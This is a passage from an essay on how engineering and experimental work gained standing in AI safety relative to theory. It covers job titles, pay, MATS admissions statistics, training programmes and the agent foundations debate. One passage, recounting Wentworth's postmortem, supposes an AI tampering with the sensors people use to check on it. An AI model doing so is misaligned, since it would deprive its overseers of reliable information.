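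Jones's evidence was a handful of anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. The first, Tom Brown, had also worked on the human preferences experiment. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the rules its machines used to exchange requests. Jones had never seen his colleagues as excited about a new hire as they were about an engineer who built university computing clusters as a hobby.

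Unlike most of the others, that last story is about esteem, and a recruiter chose to tell it to engineers.

Anthropic's titles matched his account. The company wrote on its July 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that its research and engineering hires all had the title "Member of Technical Staff". OpenAI used the same title, according to Rogers-Smith. DeepMind distinguished between research scientists and research engineers.

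A company that gives researchers and engineers the same title avoids ranking them officially, but an informal ranking can still form. Anthropic told applicants in 2025 that their experience was "strongly bimodal", with most strong in either research or engineering and few in between, and that it had built different interviews for the two groups. In a small company, colleagues would probably know which interview someone had passed even if everyone had the same title.

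### Leads and contributors

Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, a collection of career advice for alignment researchers, classified jobs by the work people do, not by their job titles. Rogers-Smith copied most of this classification into his guide. A research lead adds value mainly by choosing good projects and leading them. A research contributor adds value mainly by carrying out projects quickly, usually ones others have proposed. In experimental work, leads need strong research taste and moderate programming skill, and contributors need the reverse. The two jobs overlap, since a lead who can't run experiments will choose projects badly and a contributor constantly has to decide what to try next. A catalogue summary of Shah's advice calls the second job "research helper", which makes its lower rank clearer.

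At DeepMind, the division followed the titles fairly closely. Only scientists needed a doctorate. Both scientists and engineers could lead a project after persuading a manager and some collaborators that it was worthwhile, but the company expected this only of scientists.

The other laboratories had no such rule, but most of the people who chose and led projects there also had doctorates. The advice explains this by saying that a doctorate teaches research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. People who are already good at research might also be more likely to take doctorates, or colleagues might defer to people who have them. The pattern appeared at companies with one title as well as at the company with two, so the titles probably didn't cause it. There were exceptions, and as of April 2022 the advice counted ten people without doctorates who did a lead's work and seemed clearly worth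 funding.

The same classification shows why experimental work could take in more engineers than theory ever did. In May 2022, only Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center seemed to offer contributor jobs in theory. Newcomers could start experimental work on someone else's questions, but in theory they needed good questions of their own. 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply immediately for contributor jobs in experimental work, even without a background in machine learning. It encouraged people who could get into one of the ten best doctoral programmes to aim to become leads.

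### The team that scientists did not want to join

In 2018, a secretive DeepMind team that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) consisted mostly of research engineers, because too few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had recently set it up when Ngo arrived that year, along with a safety team that mainly hired people without the usual background in machine learning. Both teams took AGI unusually seriously. Some of Ngo's friends called the AGI team the "danger team". For a while it was developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, roughly as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

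He was on the safety team, so he is describing another team, years later, in an essay that accuses safety researchers of speeding up AI. But he has no obvious reason to misremember who staffed that team. If he is right, the engineers' presence is evidence that AGI had little prestige among DeepMind's scientists, who had other projects to choose from, but it does not show that engineers had much prestige.

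Ngo also recalls that DeepMind's most senior people were scientists with strong views about which algorithms would matter. They paid fairly little attention to the first two GPT models, which owed more to engineering than to new ideas. The company began working seriously on large language models only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving's team later used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying he had expected it to fail because the method "seemed too easy".

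Anthropic adopted the opposite taste as a principle, telling applicants in 2025 that it cared about the size of its impact and not "the sophistication of our methods". An organisation that means this will tend to admire the person who gets a simple method to work on an enormous model, and has less reason to admire a difficult proof. Engineers could already cite GPT-3 as a good argument for preferring simple methods, at least for making AI more capable.

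### The advertisements of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the two companies' job titles were more alike, since DeepMind's safety team had also informally adopted "member of technical staff". In their July appeal, Farquhar and Shah wrote that researchers also had to be fairly skilled engineers. They let candidates use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expected that most who refused would fail. Jones's test would have been much less informative by then, since an agent can write a pull request.

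Anthropic, meanwhile, advertised some jobs under the old titles. Its alignment team combined them, seeking a "Research Engineer / Scientist" to build tools, run experiments and contribute ideas and writing to papers. But its interpretability team had separate vacancies at the same time for a research scientist (Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*) and a research engineer. An earlier advertisement for the engineering job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* from 2024, was mostly about building and maintaining infrastructure for the whole team, though it also mentioned designing experiments. Anthropic's careers page of November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer mentions the shared title. Anthropic still promises engineers there as much input into the company's direction as anyone else, and says that every Anthropic paper has engineers among its authors,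 often as first author.

Degree requirements had loosened. In February 2025 Shah told applicants that DeepMind would accept research scientists without a doctorate if they could show comparable skill. Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) asks for a doctorate or equivalent practical experience, along with two years of leading a research agenda. Google required neither a doctorate nor experience of leading research for research engineers on the safety team. The scientist job is senior and on a different team, which accounts for part of the gap, but the difference is still one between a lead and a contributor.

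About half of Anthropic's technical staff had doctorates in both 2025 and 2026, and some had never been to college. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for its joint post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

Published pay varied more by company than by title. In March 2026 that joint post at Anthropic paid $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and in August Google offered research engineers on DeepMind's safety team $174,000 to $253,000. Both companies also gave equity. An engineer could therefore earn about twice the salary at Anthropic at the same rank.

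At Anthropic, the salary range for the interpretability scientist in June 2026 was $350,000 to $850,000, according to a copy of the advertisement on a jobs site. The minimum was the same as for the joint post, and the maximum was 70% higher. The higher maximum might mean that Anthropic paid more for people who could lead research, though the posts were on different teams and the company's pay was rising fast. A copy of the joint advertisement from January had listed $315,000 to $340,000.

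### Who chose the questions

Engineers became indispensable and gained a good deal of standing, but they did not become the equals of research leads across the field. They came closest at Anthropic, where they shared a title with researchers, often came first on papers, and by Jones's account excited their colleagues. First authorship is an honour in machine learning, and companies don't usually give it to people they regard as helpers. The claim that engineers had input into the company's direction is harder to credit fully, because it comes from the company's own recruiters and outsiders can't check it.

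At DeepMind, choosing research questions was more often something engineers were allowed to do than part of their job. In 2025, Shah let members of his team pick their own projects if they could find collaborators and convince him that the work might reduce risk. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called that number completely made up. An engineer with a good idea could get it adopted, but had to convince a research leader first.

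The jobs also drew prestige from the employer. Ngo suspects that he cared more about prestige when he joined OpenAI in 2021 than most people who had joined before him. An engineer there would have shared in the company's reputation regardless of what colleagues thought of engineering.

People in the field still most respected those who set research agendas. Rogers-Smith had no strong view on whether theory or experiment was more valuable, and reported that most people saw good work to do in both. He thought most of them also agreed that anyone who could become a research lead with good, novel agendas should do so. His examples of such leads were Paul Christiano, who was by then working mainly on theory, and Chris Olah, who ran experiments on neural networks.

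## Training programmes, hiring tests and who thought they could apply

A year or so after Jones's appeal, an experienced software engineer and consultant in Japan spent about 15 hours trying to find out whether AI safety could use their skills. The consultant had worried about AI since 2016 and knew that demand for engineers had risen sharply, but wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the reading had raised more questions than it answered. Organisations with apparently different plans advertised for much the same skills, and hardly any engineers in the field had described their daily work. Half of the consultant's experience was in front-end web development, and the advertisements did not make clear whether anyone wanted that.

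A research engineer who had just joined DeepMind's alignment team replied that web skills were mostly useful for building the pages on which people rate a model's answers, and that machine-learning engineers were in much higher demand. Even qualified people might not find a place, the engineer said, because a team that a hundred of them wanted to join could perhaps take only a handful a year "without imploding". The engineer knew of no groups in Asia. The consultant started relearning machine learning.

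People who say that engineering opened AI safety to more people often confuse being eligible, believing oneself eligible, and being accepted. The consultant was probably eligible for some jobs but could not tell which, and might well have failed to get any of them. Jones's appeal was meant to change whether programmers thought they were eligible, but it did little to increase the number a team could take on.

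### What applicants had to show

Few outsiders get a personal answer from DeepMind, so most have to judge their own suitability by the tests the field publishes. The best-known of these tests changed a good deal between 2014 and 2026.

| Test | What it asks for | Who does well | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research guide, 2014 | University mathematics, then MIRI's own papers | Mathematicians, with or without a doctorate | Programmers who don't write proofs |
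| An older 80,000 Hours test | A realistic chance of a place at a top-five graduate school | Students with high marks and research experience | Engineers long out of university |
| Olsson's guide, 2018 | Google-level programming and algorithms rebuilt from papers | Software engineers with a few hundred free hours | People who can't spare the time or move |
| Jones's pull-request test, 2021 | A useful change to a major machine-learning library | Experienced systems programmers | Beginners, and researchers who write poor code |
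| MATS's empirical track, 2026 | Research record, essays, references and two timed tests | People who have already done research | Good engineers with no research to show |

The graduate-school test was the hardest on working engineers. Admissions committees look at marks, research and professors' letters, and someone who has spent ten years writing excellent software may have none that are recent. Olsson and Jones removed this obstacle, and anyone could try their tests at home.

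But the new tests took a lot of time. In 2022 a student posted a guide for aspiring research engineers on LessWrong, with seven levels that ran from the basic arguments about AI risk to original experiments. Each level took at least 100 to 200 hours, so all seven took at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Olsson's minimum was lower, at 200 hours, but the student's readers might still have to learn Python.

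Researchers or engineers at seven organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research, had told the student that quickly implementing the method from a recent paper was a sign of a strong candidate. A commenter who hired engineers would have moved the reading on AI safety to the middle of the guide, because new staff could learn about safety on the job more easily than they could learn to program. Another reader pointed out that the guide prepared people to carry out someone else's research agenda rather than find a better one, and the student mostly agreed.

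### Two courses for engineers

Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit that does empirical alignment research, turned this sort of study into a bootcamp. It taught 28 people in Berkeley for three weeks in January 2022 and ran the course again that summer. Participants programmed in pairs, building neural networks from basic parts until they had working language models similar to BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers. Buck Shlegeris, who had been recruiting Haskell programmers for MIRI three years earlier, helped design the course.

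The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), in London, grew out of Redwood's material. It lasts four or five weeks and takes about 30 people at a time. Participants start with the basics of neural networks, then build a transformer and study its inner workings, train agents by reinforcement learning, and learn to evaluate language models. They spend the last week or so on a project of their own.

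Neither course taught agent foundations. ARENA put its exercises online, so a programmer in Japan could do them without getting a place, but would miss out on the teachers and contacts. The contacts mattered because people often went from one programme to another. In one count of fellowship alumni, seven had gone directly between ARENA and MATS, and thirteen between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote programme.

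### MATS from five people to 126 offers

MATS mainly offers research under a mentor, with few lessons. Ryan Kidd, who took part in a pilot, recalled that it had about five participants, all nominated from an introductory course (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast, January 2026). The early 2024 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. By summer 2026 there were about 100 mentors.

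An unsigned website that appears to hold MATS's internal analysis gives the fullest account of who got in. Its page *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026. A first screen removed only a tenth of the applicants. A scoring stage then removed about 60% of the rest, and individual mentors chose from the remaining 804.

For the empirical track, the score was

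S = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × C

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and C is soft skills such as communication. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's research is directly relevant to the projects on offer, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it is distant. T is itself made up of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

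If every skill is marked out of 100, perfect software engineering adds 10.5 points (0.35 × 0.30 × 100), perfect mathematics adds 7, and directly relevant research can add 50. A mathematician with a research mark of 90 in a distant field gets 27 points for it, while a machine-learning student with a mark of 60 gets 30. The formula favoured the student over the mathematician, but it also gave little weight to the engineering skill of the professional programmers whom Olsson and Jones had addressed. Language models did the marking, but MATS's *Autumn 2026* warns applicants that using one to write any part of the application may disqualify them, unless a form or work test expressly allows it.

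A standard timed programming test had played a larger part in selecting earlier cohorts. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on the test with their outcomes. In a random pairing of an admitted and a rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among those admitted, the correlation between the score and mentors' later ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts. The analysis concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't help people do good research at MATS, and recommends giving it less weight.

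That conclusion is too strong, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. Those admitted with low programming scores must usually have been impressive in other ways, which weakens any link between programming and performance within the group, even if programming helps a great deal. Each cohort also had only 57 to 71 people with both a score and a rating, too few to rule out a modest relationship. The results do suggest that a slightly higher score is a poor reason to prefer one strong applicant to another.

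According to MATS (2026), everything in the applications together accounted for only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so selection remained uncertain. Among references, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted who would be chosen, which gives an advantage to applicants who already know somebody in the field.

### How much theory was left

MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", but by 2026 it stood for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The programme still accepts theorists, and there may have been many reasons for the change, but its organisers evidently no longer thought "theory" was worth keeping in the name.

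Most projects had long been empirical. According to MATS, about a third of final projects in summer 2023 involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved interpretability. In the next cohort, MATS counted interpretability in 52% of presentations. Kidd's breakdown for the early 2026 cohort was 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control of AI systems, 12% "agency", 10% governance and 9% security. Agency is the closest of these categories to agent foundations, but the two are not the same.

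The summer 2026 figures probably overstate theory's share, because applicants could tick several tracks. Of the 2,203 applicants, 687 ticked Theory and 1,683 ticked Empirical. Of the 126 people who received offers, 36 had ticked Theory and 107 had ticked Empirical, so at least 17 had ticked both. Many of those may have gone to empirical mentors. Theory therefore had at most 29% of the places, and probably a good deal less.

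Theory evidently still had some appeal among newcomers. At a time when few employers were hiring for it, 31% of applicants to the field's best-known training programme ticked the box for Theory. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so not all of them were committed theorists, but they were at least willing to consider it.

The track also covers more than agent foundations, including interpretability theory, the welfare of AI systems, and work at the Alignment Research Center on explaining neural networks mathematically. Its methods are "largely paper, pen, and proof". MATS asks applicants to show that they can do hard formal work, preferably through writing that a mentor can read, and gives less weight to their formal background. MIRI asked for much the same in 2014.

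Abram Demski's group, which works on when people can justifiably trust an AI, uses the rule of thumb that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician without philosophical skill might prove theorems but be unable to tell which ones are useful. Muehlhauser worried about a similar weakness in 2013.

Only rough headcounts exist for the field as a whole. Stephen McAleese, who has published several on LessWrong, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. About 600 of them were technical, up from about 300 in 2022. Interpretability and language model safety were among his largest technical categories. Kidd, citing McAleese, put the field's growth at about 25% a year.

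### What employers told MATS in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the people they needed. The interviewers all worked with MATS ("yams" is a screen name, and this is Carson Jones, not Andy). They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors start new lines of research by linking theoretical ideas about AI risk to experiments. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris were among the examples.
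- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one what to try next. The main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

These types do not match the older division into research leads and contributors. Chris Olah, whom Rogers-Smith had called a research lead with his own novel agenda, appears here as an Iterator.

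The safety teams of the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, so they most wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, with machine-learning engineers second. Most of these organisations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas and did not need another. Organisations with ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, because management had become the bottleneck. Academics mainly wanted Iterators too, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few established topics and fewer speculative new agendas.

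Connectors were in the least demand, although most organisations would have made an exception for one with a strong record. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, said there were plenty of "idea guys" about and that many of their ideas weren't very good.

Yet yams and colleagues also had the impression that people in the field regarded a complete theoretical account of how AI might go wrong as "high-status", and that many would-be Connectors were applying to MATS. This is some of the clearest evidence that the work people admired differed from the work employers were hiring for. In 2024 a newcomer could apparently gain more admiration by proposing a grand theory of AI risk than by running someone else's experiments, but would have found it much harder to get a job that way. This evidence is only the impression of an organisation that had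 to turn many of these applicants away, and some of them may have wanted to be Connectors because they thought the field lacked new ideas.

The study is much less informative about agent foundations. Connectors are not pure theorists, since most could design and run experiments, and none of the three types really describes someone who spends the day on proofs. The interviewers warned in a footnote that there were few opportunities for theoretical work that didn't build on current AI methods.

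One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. This is a good point, since Connectors often start organisations, and yams and colleagues admitted that they had deliberately said little about founders. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that management was the team's most important vacancy and that the study undervalued research engineers. The commenter wrote that one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. yams replied that research engineers were close to Iterators anyway, and that one manager makes room for five to ten more of them.

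Late in 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still preferred Iterators, but by then their main difficulty was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed very little supervision. They most trusted recommendations from people they knew who had worked with the candidate. MATS had a reason to notice this, since it in effect provides recommendations from its mentors. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

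### What 3,654 vacancies asked for

Employers may say one thing in an interview and advertise for another. The author of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* had also analysed 3,654 vacancies in AI safety and security that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The job board's staff label each vacancy with one or more skills, and the analysis counts the labels:

| Skill | Vacancies | Share |
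|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many jobs have more than one label. Of the 758 software engineering jobs, 362 also had the research label. A programmer with no research experience would have matched the labels of the other 396 more easily. Among 645 vacancies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, information security was the most common label (49%), followed by software engineering (39%) and research (37%).

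These counts have limits. Employers fill many jobs, especially senior ones, without advertising them. One advertisement may lead to several hires, and two may be for the same post. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers important, and labels only their main skills. A more basic problem is that the "research" label covers theorists, experimenters and policy researchers alike, so it can't show whether jobs in theory became scarcer.

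Training did not simply follow demand. Nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies called for information security, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that taught it and a great many that taught research. The author also thinks that the field rewards researchers more than people who lead organisations, the reverse of most workplaces. This could help explain the mismatch, because founders who admired research would set up research fellowships, and newcomers who admired it would fill them, even when employers were just as short of other skills. The founders may also have taught research simply because it was what they knew.

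### More graduates than jobs

By 2026 the supply of trained newcomers had become very large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships that year. Many of the programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the author's unpublished research. That rate is per application, and people often apply to several programmes, so a determined applicant's chance of getting into at least one is better than 3%.

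On a rough estimate, the field would struggle to employ all these graduates. If 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025 and the number grew by 25% a year, there would be about 275 new positions in 2026, or one for every seven to nine graduates. The true ratio is probably less severe, because some people complete more than one fellowship, some go back to university, and some replace staff who leave. The headcount may also be too low. But even if these figures are well off, graduates would still outnumber new positions.

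MATS's own graduates did much better than this. MATS reported in 2026 that 75% of those who had finished before that year were working in AI safety or security. But MATS is one of the oldest and most prestigious programmes, and its figure includes people who graduated when the competition was weaker. Kidd said in January that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, much faster than the field itself.

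Some programmes nevertheless accepted fewer people than they had room for. They presumably had too few mentors or thought the remaining applicants were not good enough. More than ten employers similarly told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, that they wanted people who could start work at once and lead it independently, with years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. BlueDot's account ends by recommending its own course, but MATS's 2025 interviews support what it says about experience.

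### Did engineering widen the way in?

AI safety research clearly became more accessible in some respects. Kidd said that the median MATS fellow was 27, that about 20% had no bachelor's degree and that only 15% had a doctorate. The oldest fellow in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Thousands of people a year now get some training in AI safety research, whereas MIRI's workshops in the mid-2010s took small groups of mathematicians.

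Less need for formal qualifications is a weaker part of the case for engineering, because MIRI hadn't required a doctorate either. More people could enter empirical work mostly because there was more of it to do, including contributor jobs that theory seldom offered.

It also selected for particular abilities. In the discussion under Kidd's post on founders, an applicant with no doctorate and no technical skills described looking for a MATS mentor who would let a newcomer think about intelligence, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. A critic there complained that half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival by the end of the programme. Kidd denied this, but agreed that participants spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than earlier cohorts, which he thought was good.

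Location was still a barrier in 2026. MATS prefers fellows to work in Berkeley or London. It helps foreign fellows get American visas but not British ones, and allows remote work case by case. The consultant in Japan would have had a better chance than in 2023, but might still have had to move for three months. The programme pays for housing, meals and travel, but moving was still harder for people with families or jobs than for students. Its stipend of $6,400 a month is about a third of what a typical Bay Area software engineer earned in 2020.

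Applying alone could take most of a working week. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a programming test and three on a trial task. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account from an earlier round, records 31 hours and nine interviews in a single week. Applicants also studied unpaid beforehand, which could take a beginner more than a thousand hours.

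Experience was probably the hardest of the new barriers for engineers, because the experience that counted was increasingly in research. Of the people who finished the summer 2023 programme, 75% told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. The AI companies did need senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products, but according to the interviews of 2025, they mostly filled those jobs from their existing staff, who already knew the code. Meanwhile the field kept appealing to people in other professions, for at least a year according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to get in. Such appeals persuade more people that they are eligible, which leads to more rejections when the number of places grows more slowly than the number of applicants.

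Applicants could easily misjudge their chances in the other direction too. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by an applicant who had no machine learning on their CV and did badly on a programming test. Eight of the nine groups of mentors they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships. The ninth group, OpenAI's safety team, accepted them for autumn 2026. The application took 35 to 40 hours.

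The author sensibly advises others to apply even if they feel unqualified, but the author was not a typical beginner. They had finished a degree in mathematics and computer science in three years, interned at a well-known technology company, and written two mathematics papers, one of them with a prominent mathematician. They had ticked both Empirical and Theory. Most of the field's employers no longer wanted mathematical research done, but having done it could still help persuade them that an applicant was clever enough for other work.

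## The dispute over whether theory lost standing for good reasons

### MIRI lets its theorists go

In January 2024 MIRI, which had done more than any other organisation to give mathematics its prestige in AI safety, put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI's main hope was now an international agreement to stop the development of AI smarter than people.

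MIRI (2024) had become more pessimistic about research and slightly more hopeful about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and its researchers' median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll was nine years until AGI. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been *TIME* magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought political efforts would very probably fail, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

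MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organisation was still supporting several research programmes. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, was leaving. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop paying for the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves.

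MIRI's opinion of experimental researchers had not improved when it gave up on theory. Bourgon wrote that most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assuming those difficulties away. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. They gave up on theory because they thought the problem was very hard and time was short. One colleague dissented in a note to the January announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should hire more empirical researchers.

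In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of the departing theorists, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month and was still studying when an agent can trust its successor, the question that had led MIRI to Löb's theorem. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on. He asked readers for monthly donations, and they responded warmly. Several told him to charge more, and another pointed out that at the top level he then offered, he would need hundreds of supporters to make up a salary. When he added a $500 level, somebody promptly took it.

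A theorist could evidently lose his job and still be admired, at least on LessWrong. When people in this dispute say that theory lost standing, they mostly mean that it has fewer jobs, less money and fewer people working on it. There is much less evidence that LessWrong's regulars stopped admiring it.

### The case for the experimenters

The experimenters' best evidence is that they were right about how AI would develop. Companies built roughly what Christiano called "prosaic" AI, which requires no new discoveries about intelligence. Even Richard Ngo, now an agent foundations researcher and one of the experimenters' harshest critics, concedes this in his 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?* MIRI had wanted to replace such systems with more transparent ones, but nobody did.

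*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that people will learn to align deep learning systems the same way they learned to build them, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". This is a reasonable bet, but a programmer can find out within days whether a hack has made a model more capable, and can't find out that quickly whether it will make a far more capable future model safe.

Ngo objects that prosaic alignment was both a prediction and a research strategy, and that the prediction could come true even if the strategy was not a good one. Companies might build an AI without understanding intelligence, but researchers might still need that understanding to align it. He now hopes to apply agent foundations to neural networks for this purpose. The experimenters must therefore also assume, as Jones did in 2021, that remedies found on today's models will carry over to much stronger ones.

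Theory relies on a similar premise, that its idealised agents resemble the systems people will build. Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it could be fatal. Existing models, he wrote, don't display the phenomenon he wants to study. He thinks decades of living among agents have already given him enough information about them, and that he lacks only an understanding of it.

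Altair's model was computer science. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what a computer could and could not do without running experiments, and people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them on. Altair also said Turing was trying to build better computers, but two readers pointed out that he was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that the practical machines came later. This correction partly supports Altair, since it means theory can come before engineering with even less contact between the two than he had supposed. But it also makes Turing a poor example of someone who set out to solve a practical problem with pure theory and succeeded.

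A self-described outsider replied to Altair's essay, arguing that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the great majority that never did. The critic added that computation may have been unusually easy to define neatly, and that Altair could test his ideas on humans, who are somewhat agentic, and on language models, which are easy to question. The critic asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that explained nothing about either to apply to the first dangerous AI.

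Another reader responded by listing ideas that began in thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's guess that genes were a kind of irregular crystal. This reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that scientists had then tested every one of those ideas and discarded the ones that failed.

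This is the better argument, and Altair largely accepted it. He said that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine-learning code, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. He said he would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

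Altair and the critic also argued about esteem, which is rare in these debates. The critic had asked why anyone in AI safety should give Altair "money or status" if agent foundations was just a cute branch of mathematics. Altair answered that the entire purpose of his research was to reduce the risk from AI. The critic believed him and said he should have both. Neither suggested that the field should admire theorems for their own sake, as MIRI had once hoped mathematicians would.

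Someone else compared agent foundations to string theory, the branch of physics that critics accuse of avoiding any possible test, and asked to see a prediction about a real system. One theorist produced one. It concerned Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that Muehlhauser had discussed in 2013. The method gives every sequence x of 0s and 1s the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program therefore adds about a thousandth, and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. If x is 0101010101, the shortest programs that produce it mostly go on alternating, so nearly all the weight falls on 0 as the next symbol. No computer can calculate M exactly. The theorist had predicted that language models, without any extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences weighted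 in this way, and they apparently are.

That is a success, and it shows that the demand for predictions wasn't unfair. But it concerns learning from data, not goals or trust, and the theorist called the connection to agent foundations "very loose". It is not much for a line of research that MIRI had made its main work in 2013. Defenders can fairly say that only a handful of people ever tried, but theorists who want deference from people who run experiments every day need more than one loose example. On this point, I think theory's loss of standing among machine-learning researchers was reasonable.

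### Searching where the light is

In December 2024 the theorist John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem on the field. He compared its researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's first explanation was selection. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people's own instruments mislead them. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over many such cases, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not the problems they work on matter.

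Wentworth also thought that researchers avoid the hard problems when they meet them. In his third example, a newcomer named Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She thinks for a few seconds about how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier, which she justifies later. Wentworth blamed recruitment for this. Effective altruism student clubs, he said, supplied fairly typical science undergraduates, while the central problems needed people at about the level of a "physics postdoc". He meant their ability and knowledge rather than the credential, and he had only an undergraduate degree himself. He wanted such recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing one.

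The selection explanation is plausible, but by Wentworth's own account the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. He assumed they were not and referred doubters to other essays. One later reviewer replied that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation of problems people could solve, and that he had misjudged the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the flinching model insightful but thought good research could also come from following one's curiosity.

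Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise the theory conference ILIAD, responded to Wentworth's praise of it as a rare example of people doing the right work. He was flattered, but uneasy about seeing the conference drawn into an "alignment culture war". He thought mathematical research was neglected and possibly crucial, but he also found some mainstream work exciting. He admitted that theory might arrive too late or fail altogether while practical methods succeeded.

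He worried about a habit of dismissing mainstream ideas, and a self-satisfied sense of superiority, that had existed around MIRI for years. He thought both were getting worse as the rationalists' relative influence declined, and would antagonise people whose support theorists needed. He also thought any successful theory would have to engage with ordinary practical work anyway. He was speaking against his own interest, and his account suggests that some theorists responded to their loss of influence by rating themselves more highly.

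### What human feedback did

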